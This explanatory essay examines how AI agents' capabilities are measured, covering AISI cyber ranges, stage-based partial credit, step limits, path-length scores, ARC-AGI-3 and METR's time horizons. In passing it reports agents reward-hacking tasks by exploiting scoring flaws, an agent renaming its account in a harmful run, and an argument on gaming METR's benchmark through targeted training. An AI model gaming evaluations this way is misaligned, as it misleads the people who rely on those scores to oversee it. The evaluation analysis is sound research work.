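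AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a more secure network than the earlier ranges. Those had a planted route for the agent to find, but Zero Energy has none, so there is no intended sequence of stages to count. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the agents got only one final objective. This avoids having to choose a list of stages, but it doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to the objective.

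Both Astra models solved every completed run, so the success rate doesn't separate them either, but time and cost do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents a better starting position than intended.

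### Partial credit depends on the list of stages

An agent that completes half of the stages hasn't necessarily done half of the work. In an earlier paper on its ranges, AISI reported that the best run up to that point had completed 22 of the 32 stages in The Last Ones, or 69%. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours to get that far, which is 43% of the 14 hours it then estimated for the whole range.

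The choice of stages can change which agent is ahead. Suppose two agents each attempt a four-stage task twice and are scored on the average number of stages they complete. X completes one stage in its first run and all four in its second, so it averages 2.5. Y completes two stages in both runs, so it averages 2. If the evaluator decides that stage 2 was too coarse and splits it into five, the same runs give X an average of 4.5 and Y an average of 6.

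| | X's two runs | X's average | Y's two runs | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| Stage 2 split into five | 1 and 8 | 4.5 | 6 and 6 | 6 |

Y overtakes X, although only X completed the task. This can happen when agents are compared by their averages, which is how AISI reports its stage counts. It can't happen between two single runs through a fixed sequence, because the run that got further is ahead on every list. The Decoder reproduces a chart of The Last Ones that also marks nine milestones, the last at stage 32. Ranking agents by average milestones may give a different order from ranking them by average stages.

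One remedy is to weight each stage, for example by how long it takes a person. If stage 2 has a weight of 1, its five parts might get 0.2 each. The averages then return to 2.5 and 2, and splitting a stage no longer adds credit. But the evaluator still has to estimate the weights, and a stage that takes a person an hour may be trivial for an agent.

Scoring a plan only by its end result can give credit to plans that skip necessary steps. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores plans for household robots by the share of goal conditions that are true at the end. In one task, the robot must open a gift basket and put a candle in it. If a plan leaves out the opening, the software that checks it logs an error but continues, and the plan can still earn credit for the goal. The paper therefore reports two pass rates. An "engine pass" requires only that all goal conditions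 hold, while a "strict pass" also requires that no action violated its preconditions.

In the basket example, the missing stage is a mistake, since no real robot can put a candle into a closed basket. In other tasks, a missing stage may be a shortcut. Suppose an agent reaches stage 20 by a route that skips stages 12 to 15. The evaluator can credit it with 20 stages for how far it got, or with the 16 it completed. Crediting 20 makes more sense if the stages measure progress toward the goal, and crediting 16 makes more sense if each stage tests a separate skill. If nobody foresaw the route and none of it is on the list, a very capable agent could get a low score until it reaches the final goal.

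### A headline number for steps

Exponential View, a technology newsletter, proposed tracking AI progress by "99% step-length", the number of steps a system can complete at 99% reliability, and estimated it at about 100 steps in 2025. The measure is appealing because someone who delegates work needs to know how much an agent can do without being checked, and a 50% chance of success is rarely good enough.

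In a simple model where any error is fatal, an agent with a 99% chance of completing all 100 steps gets each step right 99.99% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all 100 only 37% of the time. A headline figure of 99% could describe either agent, even though their error rates per step differ by a factor of a hundred.

Like any step horizon, step-length also depends on what the evaluator counts as a step. In Minecraft, 100 keyboard-and-mouse actions take five seconds of play, while 100 gathering or crafting skills of average length take two and a half hours. A step-length of 100 would be trivial in the first case and impressive in the second.

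Changing what counts as a step affects trends less than it affects the step counts themselves. If the evaluator combines every ten steps into one for all models, an increase from 100 to 200 steps becomes an increase from 10 to 20, which is still a doubling. But trends are only comparable if the definition of a step stays the same over time, and it hasn't. An agent that switches from single tool calls to writing programs needs fewer steps for the same job, so its 99% step-length could stay flat while the amount of work it completes grows a lot.

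### Limiting how many actions an agent may take

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, wants the law to use the length of agents' action sequences. Some rules, such as the EU's AI Act, use the computation that went into training a model as a sign of how dangerous it might be. Osogami argues that this misses agents that get much of their ability from computation while they run. That computation is hard to regulate because agents can store results for later use or share the work among several copies. Regulators also can't observe the full state of the world to see whether an agent has made it less safe, but the agent's actions are easy to record.

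In its simplest form, his rule would let an agent take $T$ actions in a row without human involvement once there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low risk. After $T$ actions, the agent would have to either stop or continue only under human supervision. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a limit on sequence length, an explanation of how they count length, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. If several agents pass work to each other, the limit would apply to their combined actions.

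Suppose an agent may make at most 50 tool calls in a row, and its developer adds an action that runs a script of up to 20 calls. The agent can now make 1,000 calls within its limit of 50 actions. Osogami concedes that length depends on how the action space is defined, and under his scheme developers define both the actions and how to count them. He expects them to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work, but that also gives them a reason to choose large actions.

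Osogami partly addresses this by requiring every permitted action to be acceptable by itself. He considers an agent unready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended to check. An action that runs any program the agent writes would presumably fail this test, as would most coding agents, which makes the rule very strict. The restriction on permitted actions would exclude these agents, not the limit on length. The limit would mean more if a regulator fixed the list of permitted actions for each type of agent. Osogami does envision separate action lists and limits for different types, but he lets developers define them, subject to review.

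Osogami also suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world. By that count, the 98-step run in which an agent renamed its account "Alex Turner" was two actions long, so even a limit of ten would not have prevented the harm. He doesn't claim that longer sequences are always more dangerous, only that the number of dangerous possibilities grows with length. That growth also makes the required evidence hard to collect. With 20 permitted actions, there are about ten trillion sequences of length ten, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. They would mostly learn about the sequences that current agents usually produce, and a new model may produce others.

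### Success weighted by path length

Other scores treat steps as a cost. Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed the best-known score of this kind in 2018 for robots that find their way through buildings. For $N$ attempts, success weighted by path length is

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took. Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres in each of four attempts. The robot arrives after 10, 20 and 40 metres in the first three and fails in the fourth. Its score is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4$, or about 0.44.

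The robot must also declare that it has arrived. Otherwise, a robot that passed the goal by accident would get credit for a short path. Hartmann and Koller note that a task is easier when the environment detects success by itself, because the agent doesn't need to know that it has finished.

A single score that combines success and efficiency doesn't show which one is lacking. A robot that always arrives, but by routes twice as long as necessary, has an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 0.5. A robot that gets lost half the time but otherwise takes the shortest route has the same score, though most people who need something delivered would prefer the first robot.

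Because Anderson and colleagues measure paths in metres, their score doesn't depend on whether a robot moves a quarter of a metre or a whole metre per action. But turning on the spot adds no distance, so a robot that stops every metre to look around loses no points. ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household chores, counts actions instead, including turns, so its scores again depend on which actions the agent can choose from. Suppose an agent that faces east must reach a point four squares east and four squares north. Going straight east and then straight north takes eight moves and one turn, or nine actions. Zigzagging one square at a time takes eight moves and seven turns, or 15 actions, so it scores 9/15, or 0.6. If the agent could move north or east without turning, both routes would take eight actions and score 1.

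A ratio is still less sensitive to a new vocabulary than a plain count is. If the vocabulary shortens the agent's path and the shortest path by the same factor, the score doesn't change. The score changes in the grid example because the new vocabulary removes turns, and only one of the two paths has many of them.

### Scores in planning competitions

The International Planning Competition uses a similar ratio for planners that don't have to find the best possible plan. For each problem a planner solves, it gets

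$$\frac{C^*}{C},$$

where $C$ is the cost of its plan and $C^*$ is the cost of the best plan known to the organizers. An unsolved problem scores 0, and the planner's total is the sum over all problems. Korf's macro table for the Tower of Hanoi, for example, moves ten discs in 2,036 moves when 1,023 are enough, so at a cost of 1 per move it would score 0.50.

Planners may use macro-operators internally, but they must submit their plans in the operators of the published problem. Korf's table would count as 2,036 moves, not ten macros. The organizers can weight operators differently, so that a long drive counts for more than loading a parcel. These rules remove much of the freedom to choose a convenient set of operators, though whoever wrote the problem still had to choose one.

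The ratio has a peculiar weakness, because the best known plan may not be the best plan. Suppose planners X and Y solve two problems at these costs:

| | X's cost | Y's cost | Best known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Problem 2 | 50 | 42 | 42 |

X scores $1 + 0.84 = 1.84$ and Y scores $0.8 + 1 = 1.80$, so X wins. Then somebody finds a plan for Problem 1 with a cost of only 20. X's total drops to $0.5 + 0.84 = 1.34$ and Y's to $0.4 + 1 = 1.40$. Y is now ahead, although neither planner's plans have changed. Problem 1 now counts for less because both planners did poorly on it compared with the new plan.

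Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, measure waste in software agents from the other direction, as the cost beyond what was needed:

$$R = \frac{C_{\text{actual}} - C_{\min}}{C_{\min}}.$$

If a repair needs only 20 units of resources and the agent uses 100, $R$ is 4, meaning the agent used five times the necessary amount. The competition's formula would give 0.2 for the same run. Yin and Feng count time, tokens, tool calls and files read as resources, and they calculate $R$ only for successful runs. They can measure the minimum because their main benchmark consists of 121 simulated code edits, each built with a known solution that uses the fewest resources, which few real tasks have.

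For a single run, $R$ and the competition's ratio contain the same information, but their averages can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent uses exactly the necessary amount on one task and nine times the necessary amount on another, while a second agent uses four times the necessary amount on both. The second agent does better on average $R$, with 3 against 4, but the first does better on average ratio, with 0.56 against 0.25. $R$ has no upper limit, so one very wasteful run can dominate an agent's average, while the ratio barely distinguishes between large and very large waste.

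### ARC-AGI-3 and the square of efficiency

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. Nobody needs to calculate the shortest solution, because the standard is how many actions people take. Under the scoring rule published at the launch, the human baseline $h$ for a level is the second-lowest number of actions among people playing the game for the first time. An agent that completes the level in $a$ actions scores

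$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right),$$

and an agent that doesn't complete it scores 0. Later levels count for more when the level scores are averaged, with level 2 weighted twice as heavily as level 1, level 3 three times as heavily, and so on.

Take a game with three levels and a baseline of 20 actions for each. An agent completes the first level in 20 actions and the second in 40, then gets stuck on the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is

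$$\frac{1\times 1 + 2\times 0.25 + 3\times 0}{1+2+3} = 25\%.$$

Without the square and the weights, the same performance would score 50%. An agent that completed every level of every game with four times as many actions as the baseline would score about 6%. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can therefore mean that an agent can't solve the games, or that it needs many more actions than the baseline to solve them.

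An action here is one move in the game, such as pressing a direction key or clicking on a square, and it is the same for people and agents. Anything that happens between moves is not counted, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before it presses a key without lowering its score. People often press keys just to see what happens, because for them a keypress takes less effort than careful thought. The comparison is a fair measure of how much a person or agent learns from each action, but not of total effort.

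At the launch, the leading models all scored below 1%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to OpenAI. The published rule caps each level's score at 1, so the 99.9% doesn't show how much more efficient than people the model was, and the benchmark has little room left to show improvement. The same model never worked out how to use the switches in November's maze experiment, so the result doesn't extend to every game with unexplained rules.

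### What a step limit does to a score

Every benchmark limits how long an agent can run, and that limit affects the results. In January 2025, researchers at ByteDance compared their UI-TARS model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OSWorld's desktop tasks under two step limits.

| Limit | UI-TARS | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| 50 actions | 24.6% | 22.0% |

UI-TARS led Claude by 7.8 percentage points with 15 actions and by 2.6 with 50. With more actions, Claude could do many of the tasks it had failed with 15.

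A limit on actions also favours agents that get more done with each action. Even if all three agents in the playlist task knew exactly what to do, a limit of twelve actions would stop the one that uses a mouse before it could play anything. The agents that call functions or write Python would pass.

Limiting tokens instead of actions doesn't fully solve this, because an agent that rereads its history at every turn uses more tokens over many small turns than over a few large ones. In the plotting bug example, the agent read 324,000 tokens over 24 turns. If it did the same work in 12 turns that each added twice as much text, it would read 156,000. A limit of 200,000 tokens would stop the first run and let the second finish.

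AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on the shorter cyber tasks it uses to calculate time horizons. It says that without this limit, the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, but keeps it to make results comparable over time. In Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its twelve successes into failures.

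ARC Prize's launch rules limit an agent to five times the human baseline number of actions on each level. The limit barely lowers the agent's score on that level, because finishing any later would earn less than 4%. But an agent that can't finish a level can't go on to the next one, and the later levels carry the most weight.

Evaluators can make limits less misleading by reporting how many runs reached them. AISI goes further for The Last Ones by plotting the average number of completed stages against tokens spent. The chart shows how each model would have done under any smaller budget, and most of the curves for recent models are still rising at 100 million tokens.

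## Human time as the unit and how a time horizon is computed

A keypress in a video game and a command in a code repository are too different to count together. Human time puts both kinds of task on one scale by measuring how long each task takes a skilled person. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein explained why METR wanted such a scale. Most benchmarks cover one field and a narrow range of difficulty, and models solve nearly everything in them after a few years. To follow progress from 2017 to 2025, researchers had to judge intuitively how much harder the 2025 benchmarks were than the 2017 ones.

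Kwa and colleagues give these examples from METR's tasks:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

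The fourth task is 56 minutes long whether an agent does it in one step or thirty. Agents X and Y, from the form-filling macro example, wouldn't have swapped ranks if the evaluator had measured their tasks in human minutes, because giving an agent a macro doesn't change how long a task takes a person.

### Whose time, and with which tools

Human time still depends partly on the choice of actions, because people use tools too. At one move per second, moving ten discs by hand in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 17 minutes, while a programmer might need five minutes to write a short program that does it. With twenty discs, the programmer still needs five minutes, but moving the discs by hand takes twelve days without a break. The length of a task therefore depends on which tools the person may use. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the agents, which at least makes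 the two comparable.

Human time also depends on the person. Rein gives the example of writing a short script to process a data file, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one perhaps 15 to 30. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. People picked at random wouldn't normally do this work, so their times would be of little use to an employer.

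Timing only people who know the field can give two tasks the same human time even when one seems harder, a problem the interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised with Rein. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation, for someone who knows how. Far fewer people can solve the equation, so it seems harder in some sense.

Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out as far as possible. Many benchmarks already test models on questions that few people can answer, and models had become very good at them, but the same models often failed at errands such as booking a flight. Rein thinks the time a competent person needs for a task comes closer to measuring this weakness. He described the number of actions a task requires as one intuition for what METR wants to measure. But he called the idea "mushy" and expected actions to be harder to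 estimate than time, so human time is partly a substitute for a step count.

Human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an agent. In one of METR's longer tasks, the solver must find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Rein says this task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. The solver has to know which published attack to adapt, and an agent that has read all the literature may find this much easier than the task's human time suggests.

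How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on these problems than they would have predicted from the maintainers' times, but about as well as they would have predicted from the contractors' times. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 137-minute horizon would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes of work by someone who already knew the code.

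### Why a thousand problems are not one long task

METR requires a task to be a coherent unit that can't be "trivially split into independent pieces", because measuring time alone doesn't show where one task ends and the next begins. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore don't make a thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words for one fact isn't a long task either, because many people could each search part of the text.

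Without this rule, an evaluator could get almost any horizon by bundling problems and choosing a pass mark. Suppose an agent solves 60% of one-hour problems. If a bundle of a thousand such problems counts as a pass when at least 550 answers are right, the agent passes more than 99.9% of the time and appears to have a horizon of over a thousand hours. If every answer must be right, it has essentially no chance of passing. Neither result measures whether the agent can do a thousand-hour task in which each part depends on the last.

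Some of the puzzle experiments also look shorter under this rule. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single answer and still be right at least 80% of the time. At five seconds per number, this would take a person three hours. But ten people could each add up a tenth of the numbers and then combine the subtotals, so it isn't a three-hour task in METR's sense. The list of moves for the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi can be divided too. The largest disc moves only once, in the middle, and the positions of the other nine at that point are known in advance, so one person could write the 511 moves before it and another the 511 moves after it. These lists are long by step count, which is a fair measure if the aim is to test whether a model can keep executing a known procedure. But a step count doesn't distinguish them from a debugging job in which each repair reveals the next problem.

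Real projects often fall between a bundle of separate tasks and a single task in which every step depends on the one before. For example, a program might have three separate parts that take 30 hours each, plus 10 hours to make them work together. One person would need 100 hours, while three people could finish in 40. METR's rule gives no exact point at which a split stops being trivial. This matters little for a nine-minute bug fix but a lot for a task that takes weeks, since people routinely divide work of that size among a team.

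### From 170 tasks to one number

The 170 tasks in the 2025 paper came from three collections. METR wrote 66 tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. The other seven were the research engineering problems of RE-Bench, which METR rated at eight hours each. A program scores all the tasks.

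METR then collected 807 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. It asked them to work as fast as they could, and *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that METR paid extra for speed or success. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks and 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

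The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times: multiply the $n$ times together and take the $n$th root. If three people finish in 20, 45 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt[3]{20 \times 45 \times 240} = 60 \text{ minutes},$$

while the ordinary average is 102. METR chose the geometric mean because some people take many times longer than others, and one slow attempt would otherwise dominate. The failed attempts don't count at all. Rein acknowledges that a failure by a competent person is also evidence that a task is hard. Medical statisticians have methods for using such cases, where observation stops before the event has happened, but METR would have needed more attempts per task to apply them well.

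Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. METR now uses six runs, with a limit on tokens and time. Before the main test, METR tries scaffolds on a separate, smaller set of tasks and fixes faults that have nothing to do with the model's ability. Afterwards, reviewers look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. They then decide whether to change the score. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model. GPT-2 couldn't work in an agent loop because it could only continue a text. Rein didn't remember exactly how METR tested it, but said one reasonable way is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers.

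METR then counts every run as a pass or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. Others are scored on a continuous scale, and for these METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For HCAST, the mark is the target score that the people were trying to reach. RE-Bench problems have no natural end, since a program can nearly always be made a little faster, so METR set their length at eight hours and used the average score that people had reached after seven to nine hours as the pass mark. An agent that scores just below the mark fails and gets no partial credit.

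METR then fits a curve to each agent's passes and failures:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task, $t$ is the task's human time, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The human attempts determine $t$, while $h$ and $\beta$ are the values that best match the agent's results. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, $\log h - \log t$ is 0, so the predicted chance of success is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%.

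With natural logarithms, the same formula is easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Doubling the length of a task therefore divides the odds of success by $2^{\beta}$, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from one hour to two. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this assumption fails for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

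Some tasks are variants of each other, and METR reduces their influence by weighting each task by $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks in its family. Nine variants of a problem then count as much as three unrelated tasks.

METR's approach resembles item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of test items together from which items each person passed. In that theory, an item is hard if few test-takers pass it. METR uses the same kind of curve but bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, before any agent has tried it. The result is therefore in minutes, but a task's human time may not match how hard the task is for an agent.

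### GPT-5 as an example

METR's report on GPT-5 from August 2025, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, gave the model a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two numbers are enough to recover the slope of the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so

$$4 = \left(\frac{137}{25}\right)^{\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 5.48} \approx 0.81.$$

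For a task that takes a person eight hours (480 minutes), the odds of success are $(137/480)^{0.81} \approx 0.36$, so the probability of success is $0.36/1.36$, or about 26%. Under a constant hazard with the same 50% horizon, the probability would be $2^{-480/137}$, or about 9%.

| Human time of the task | GPT-5's chance on METR's curve | Under a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 95% |
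| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 24 hours | 13% | 0.07% |

The two curves have the same 50% horizon but differ at nearly every other task length, so someone who knows only that horizon can't tell whether GPT-5 is worth trying on an eight-hour job. If the result is quick to check and the check is reliable, a 26% chance of success might make the attempt worthwhile, while a 9% chance might not.

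The 137 minutes describe how long people took, so they are also not how long GPT-5 can run. An agent that checks an inbox once a minute for a year runs for a long time, but it only repeats a tiny task.

GPT-5's 137-minute horizon reflects its average performance across the tasks in METR's suite, so a user can't expect a 50% chance of success on every task that takes a person that long. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near that length. Most of the suite's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found different horizons in other fields and expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

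An eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean an agent can replace an employee for a day. An employee knows the project, deals with other people and often works toward goals a program can't score. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works, and found that among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones.

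### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues measured the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

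The earliest and latest models in the record give a rough check on the fitted doubling time. GPT-2, from February 2019, has a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, has a horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, which makes 193 days per doubling. The fitted line gives a slightly longer doubling time because o3 lies above it.

In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with one of 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR also changed the software it used to run the tests, but most of the changes in the horizons came from the new tasks and from chance.

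| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

A single model can have several published horizons. The horizon for o3 is 94 minutes on the original suite in this table, 110 in the paper, and 121 on the January suite. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than an hour although the model had not changed. A horizon can therefore be interpreted only alongside the suite it comes from.

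The new suite lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which also made recent progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. Doubling times seem less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the human times enter the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time.

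The suite soon became too easy. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was around 12 hours. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This is because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) points out that no task took longer than 30 hours. If an agent completes most of the tasks, only the few longest ones show where its success rate drops to 50%, so one broken task or lucky run can change the measured horizon a lot.

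METR extended the range of its tasks on 20 November 2026 with a new suite, TH2, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with some that require judgment and can't be checked automatically. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by the news site The Information, says that on the new measurements OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

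Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, projected forward from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. She noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that at the pace of 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, a full working week, weeks before then. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models' horizons come from different task suites, and January's revision showed that new tasks alone can raise a horizon by half.

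Whether progress sped up again during 2026 is less clear. Newsroom America contrasts the update with an original plot showing the horizon doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper's figure was seven. Four months is closer to the 131 days that METR measured in January for models since 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 131 days for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024.

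Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a time horizon of one month of work, which they put at 167 hours. Extending the trend from 2019, they expected this to happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but noted that the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 could bring it forward to 2027 or even late 2026. A 40-hour horizon is about two doublings short of one month. If each doubling took 3.6 months, a model with a one-month horizon would arrive around the middle of 2027.

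## How far a time horizon depends on tasks, timings and the fitted curve

A forecast that counts doublings from 40 hours to a month of work needs a starting horizon and a doubling time, and the starting horizon is less certain. For example, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

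METR (2026) computes these intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws task families from the suite at random, so that some appear several times and others not at all, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way. It fits the curve to the resampled data and repeats the process many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It shows how much the result might have differed if METR had written other tasks of the same kind, but it doesn't account for errors in the human times or any fault in the curve.

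Horizons vary so much because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5's curve crosses 50% at 137 minutes with a slope of about 0.81. If the agent had succeeded 55% of the time at that length, and the slope were the same, its horizon would have been

$$137 \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/0.81} \approx 176 \text{ minutes}.$$

Five extra percentage points lengthen the horizon by 28%.

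### A few long tasks

Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of the interval is an extrapolation.

The new suite of January 2026, which changed some horizons by more than half, was larger than the old one. METR had also removed or repaired tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The added long tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human timings for five of the longest tasks, down from six.

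METR notes that most of the new horizons lie within the old confidence intervals. This offers limited reassurance, because those intervals describe the variation expected from a completely new draw of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them.

Leaving tasks out can have a similar effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, and METR checked whether models did better on these. For most models, removing them changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from four of the 228 tasks, all research engineering problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 solved them in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not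 trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 is good at this type of problem in general.

In December 2025, a blogger called shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on a few topics. The best models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Most of them were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, and METR had published descriptions of the tasks. A developer could buy training data on both topics, and one or two extra successes would raise the horizon significantly.

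A weakness in one topic might have had the opposite effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. The model solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, which suggests a horizon above one hour. But it solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. shash42 guesses that this was because most of the six were cybersecurity contests and Anthropic was wary of training its models to hack.

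Developers have their own reasons to train models on programming and security, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that this could have the same effect as aiming at METR's tasks, which it doesn't accuse anyone of doing. Anthropic's assurance about the public tasks doesn't answer this argument, because the argument is about training on topics rather than on particular tasks. Thomas Kwa accepts much of it in a January 2026 note for METR. Developers can train a model on any kind of task that a program can grade, so METR would need more realistic tasks than the developers' own to avoid overestimating how well models do in real work.

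### Slow people, fast people and people who gave up

The human times also add errors. Contractors took much longer than maintainers on METR's own code, so the choice between newcomers and insiders could change a horizon more than anything else here. METR chose newcomers, which is reasonable because the agents are new to the code too. On smaller choices, Kwa says that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make tasks about 25% longer, and that top engineers would have been faster than METR's contractors.

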